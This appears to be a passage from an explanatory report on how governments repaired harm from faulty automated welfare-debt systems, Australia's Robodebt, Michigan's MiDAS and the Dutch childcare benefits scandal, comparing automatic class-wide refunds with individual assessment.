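| Reverse or refund | Pays the missed benefit without waiting for an application | The money goes to a closed bank account |
| Correct records elsewhere | Sends a correction to everyone who received the word "ineligible", such as the council's housing office | The housing office has already passed its copy on |
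| Compensate | Pays for losses that followed, such as a landlord's late fee | People who kept no receipts get nothing |
| Check completeness | Has an outsider look for cases the agency missed | The outsider checks only the cases on the agency's list |

The agency should stop enforcing the payment suspensions as soon as it suspects the fault, because finding the affected cases may take months and people go without money in the meantime. It can resume the suspension for anyone it later finds was ineligible.

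HMRC's count of wrongly suspended families changed by thousands when it corrected its records, so an agency shouldn't be the only one to check its list of affected people. An outside auditor should draw a random sample from the suspensions that are not on the list. The invented agency has 4,100 of these. If the auditor examines 200 and finds five caused by double payments, the list is probably missing about 100 people. Even if the auditor finds none, up to 1.5% of the 4,100, or about 60 people, could still be missing (at 95% confidence).

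### How Robodebt created false debts

Robodebt is the common name for an Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest compensation, dates the scheme from about July 2015 to November 2019. The system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the fortnightly average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference. Anyone who did not explain it well enough owed a debt.

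Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefit with no earnings. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so averaging assigns her A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. Assume a simplified benefit of A$600 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$150.

| | Real income per fortnight | Averaged income | Benefit she received | Benefit due on the averaged income |
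|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None | A$175, which she never claimed |
| 13 fortnights on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$600 | A$175 |

The system would calculate that she was overpaid A$425 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,525. She reported every fortnight correctly and owes nothing. The two halves of the year do not cancel out, because the system checked for overpayments only in the fortnights when she was on benefit.

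Income averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people on benefits don't. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

Before Robodebt, staff generally treated a mismatch with tax records as a reason to investigate, and could ask an employer for payroll details before raising a debt. The new scheme removed most of this work and left recipients to find old payslips themselves. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* reports that the system issued debt notices without human oversight. People who had moved house or whose old employer had closed could therefore be given a debt because they had not disproved it.

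Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to consider what people actually earned each fortnight. According to the inquiry's report, which Beach quotes, the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

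### Why losing at the tribunal did not stop it

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. Each ruling settled one person's case, and the government went on using the method against other recipients. They could not easily learn from the rulings because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions on social security.

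The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments identify significant tribunal decisions and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish them. It also recommended that the benefits agency stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows otherwise, and that the government consider creating a body to audit automated decisions. If the agency had paused collection during disputes, it would have had less to gain from continuing to use a disputed method.

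The scheme ended only after one recipient, Deanna Amato, took her case to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt, which rested on averaged income, was invalid. According to Beach, the government had by then unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

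### Repairing Robodebt in three rounds

In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund the money it had collected on averaged debts, and repayments began that July. It could refund the whole group because its records showed which debts were based on averaging. Recipients did not have to prove what they had earned. Some had probably received too much benefit, but the debts were invalid whatever the true amount.

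The second round was a class action settlement of A$112 million, which the Federal Court approved in June 2021. Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that it covered legal costs and interest for some of the people affected. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021) reports that 680 people objected. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement, was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful.

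The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action used them in 2024 to try to reopen the settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed to a new settlement without admitting liability, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. It provides A$475 million in compensation, on top of the refunds and the earlier settlement, and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs.

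Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment:

| Choice | Who can have it | What they must show | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger fixed payment | People who paid money on an averaged debt, except those whose recalculated debt was at least as large as what they had paid | Nothing | A$1,750 |
| Smaller fixed payment | People who paid nothing, and those whose recalculated debt was at least as large as what they had paid | That the debt caused them some loss | A$1,000 |
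| Individual assessment | Anyone in either group | Each loss, and that the debt contributed to it | Up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness and A$20,000 for distress that followed a financial loss; no fixed limit on the financial loss itself |

People have to choose before they know which option will pay them more. Someone with a large loss but few documents may get more from the fixed payment. People whose debt was based on income details they gave in response to a Robodebt notice get nothing.

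Only people who registered by May 2026 can receive money from the new settlement, whereas the 2020 refunds did not require an application. Services Australia, the benefits agency, schedules the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and expects individual payments to start in mid-2028, according to its page *New robodebt class action settlement* (updated 21 October 2026). In the judgment, Beach had estimated that the individual payments would be complete by the end of July 2028, so some may well come later than that.

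### MiDAS: checking every accusation again

The US state of Michigan made a similar mistake two years before Robodebt began. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud without human review. One of the system's methods was to spread an employer's reported quarterly wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter. MiDAS also sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and could treat a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, plus interest.

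The agency later reviewed the accusations one by one. In an initial batch of 22,427 decisions that the computer had made alone, it found that 93% were wrong. By August 2017 it had reviewed about 40,000 such decisions and found that 85% were wrong. It also reviewed about 22,600 decisions in which a person had played some part and found that 44% were wrong, which meant that thousands of people had been falsely accused despite human involvement. That involvement may have reduced errors, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

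Michigan refunded about $21 million. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights, and that October the state agreed to pay another $20 million. Reviewing every case worked reasonably well here because the agency did not wait for complaints. A review limited to people who had appealed would have missed anyone who never opened the notice accusing them.

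### The Dutch childcare benefits recovery

The Dutch tax authority wrongly demanded that tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefit, often whole years of it over small mistakes. From 2013 it used a risk model to select some applications for checks, but strict rules and officials' own suspicions caused much of the harm. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The recovery covers benefits from 2005 to October 2019. Parents could register until the end of 2023, and about 69,000 did, according to the government announcement *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (Rijksoverheid, 2026). A quick first test decided who would get €30,000 early. The government then assessed cases in more detail, refunded money that the authority should not have reclaimed, and sometimes added to the €30,000. It had completed almost all of these full assessments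 by the end of 2025.

Of the 43,753 recognised victims, 14,805 (about a third) had failed the first test but passed the full assessment, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to the Dutch parliament. Another 92 were recognised only after they objected to the full assessment.

The full assessment was therefore necessary for many parents, but not for all. About 60% of victims, or roughly 24,000 parents, ended up with exactly €30,000. At most 14,805 of them were recognised as victims through the full assessment, so it apparently changed neither the status nor the payment of the other 9,000 or more.

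The compensation scheme may also have accepted too many people. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven people close to the assessments, that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that, according to NRC, senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and that this delayed help for real victims. If NRC is right, the overpayment comes to at least €600 million.

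The minister responsible, state secretary Sandra Palmen, rejected the claim in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). On the parents who supposedly never answered the authority's letters, she argues that postal records show only that the authority sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent replied. She says nobody could establish the number without repeating every assessment, which she refuses to do, and that parents may keep the money. Her position is fair to parents who relied on a promise of certainty, but it also means the dispute about the 20,000 will probably never be settled.

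The slowest part is compensation for further losses, such as a home or a job. More than 20,000 parents had applied by 1 June 2026, and Palmen expected about 26,000 in the end. A commission that assessed actual losses had a queue of about 9,000, which she said would take another 10 to 20 years to clear. The government has therefore moved most of these parents to two routes that use standard amounts for common kinds of loss.

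Those routes are also behind schedule. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that one of them, run by the foundation SGH, was finishing about 300 claims a month in September 2026. It needs to finish at least 675 a month to meet the government's end-of-2027 target. At 300 a month, the roughly 7,250 claims SGH had in July would take two years.

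Legal deadlines have not made the process faster. By the end of 2025, courts had ordered the recovery organisation 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it had missed the date 14,083 times. In June 2026 the country's highest administrative court concluded that financial penalties for lateness no longer worked as an incentive. The recovery had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, of a planned €11.3 billion. About €1.7 billion of this went to the €30,000 payments and awards from full assessments, and the rest covered administration and other help, such as paying off parents' debts.

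### Automatic repair or individual assessment

All three repairs took longer than anyone affected could reasonably wait.

| Scheme | Time until it stopped | Time from then until repair |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 4 years 4 months | 8 months until refunds began; more than 8 years until individual compensation |
| MiDAS fraud decisions | 1 year 10 months | 2 years until the review was complete; 7 years until the damages settlement |
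| Dutch childcare benefits | About 14 years | 8 years, if the government meets its target |

The main choice in each was between giving a whole class the same repair automatically and assessing people one by one.

| | Automatic repair for a class | Individual assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Robodebt refunds began within months | MiDAS cases took two years; the queue for Dutch damages would have taken 10 to 20 |
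| Cost | Mostly the repayments themselves, about A$751 million for Robodebt | Staff, lawyers and evidence as well; Robodebt's A$475 million settlement allows up to A$60 million for administration, including the fixed payments |
| Overpayment | Some people keep money they were not entitled to | Less in principle, though the Dutch dispute shows that it can still happen |
| Fairness | Someone who lost a home gets the same treatment as someone who lost a week's rent | The payment can match the loss, but people without documents or legal help do worse |

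The Dutch government assessed people individually to decide who qualified, then gave most of them the same €30,000. The scheme therefore combined the slowness of individual assessment with the imprecision of a flat payment.

An agency can estimate which method costs less. Automatic repair is cheaper if

share of the class not entitled × average payment < cost of assessing one case

Suppose that each of the invented agency's suspensions cost the claimant £1,000 in missed benefit, and that an hour's assessment costs £40. Automatic repair is cheaper than assessing each case if less than 4% of the class is ineligible. Everyone whose suspension came from a double payment was eligible, so the agency should pay all 280 without assessing them. But if it paid all 4,380 people it suspended that year, 62% of the money would go to ineligible claimants, an average of about £616 in wrong payments per case.

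By the same calculation, a large flat payment is hard to give automatically. If the payment is €30,000, even a €1,000 assessment would save money if more than one applicant in 30 was not entitled. Refunds are easier to automate because nobody gets back more than the agency took from them.

The formula leaves out the people whom an assessment wrongly rejects. If an hour-long assessment identifies 70% of wrong suspensions, as in the earlier example, 504 of the agency's 1,680 wrongly suspended claimants would still go without their money. The first Dutch test did about as badly. An agency should accept some overpayment to avoid wrongly rejecting people, particularly where the agency caused the original error and a month without income does serious harm.

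On this evidence, it is best to refund automatically whatever the agency took, add a modest fixed sum for people who had to pay, and assess only larger losses individually. Nobody should have to wait for an assessment to get the refund. Redress for Robodebt roughly followed this order, but the rounds came years apart and people had to register for the fixed sum.

A claimant should also be able to ask for an individual assessment without risking the fixed sum. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) warns Dutch parents that an individual calculation can come out lower than the standard offer, because it examines the amount and cause of each loss more closely. Guaranteeing the standard offer as a minimum would cost more and might attract weak claims. But without a guarantee, parents with serious losses and poor records have good reason not to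 ask for an individual assessment.

According to SBS, the Royal Commission into Robodebt thought a compensation scheme would be too complex and preferred higher benefit rates. Higher rates would have quickly helped people on low incomes, including those Robodebt never affected, but not victims who no longer claimed benefits. One welfare group said compensation was still necessary.

### What money did not restore

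Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that the inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Under the 2026 settlement, people close to someone who died this way can claim compensation, but only if the death contributed to a recognised psychiatric illness in the claimant. Beach wrote that no amount of money could be adequate for the suffering the scheme had caused.

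Repayment also comes too late to undo many of the losses a debt causes. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* describes a Dutch mother from whom the authority reclaimed or withheld about €200,000 over eight benefit years, part of it correctly. From 2017 it seized so much of her pay that she kept €1,359 a month from a gross salary of about €3,718. She told the court that she had twice lost her home because of the debts, and the state did not dispute this. She eventually received €197,092 and said that all of it went to paying debts.

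Her three children received fixed payments of €6,000 to €8,000 each under a separate scheme. The state argued that these payments were enough, but a court in The Hague ruled that the children could claim damages of their own, while stressing that their case was exceptional. Their mother's wages had been seized until 2022, when the eldest was about 16.
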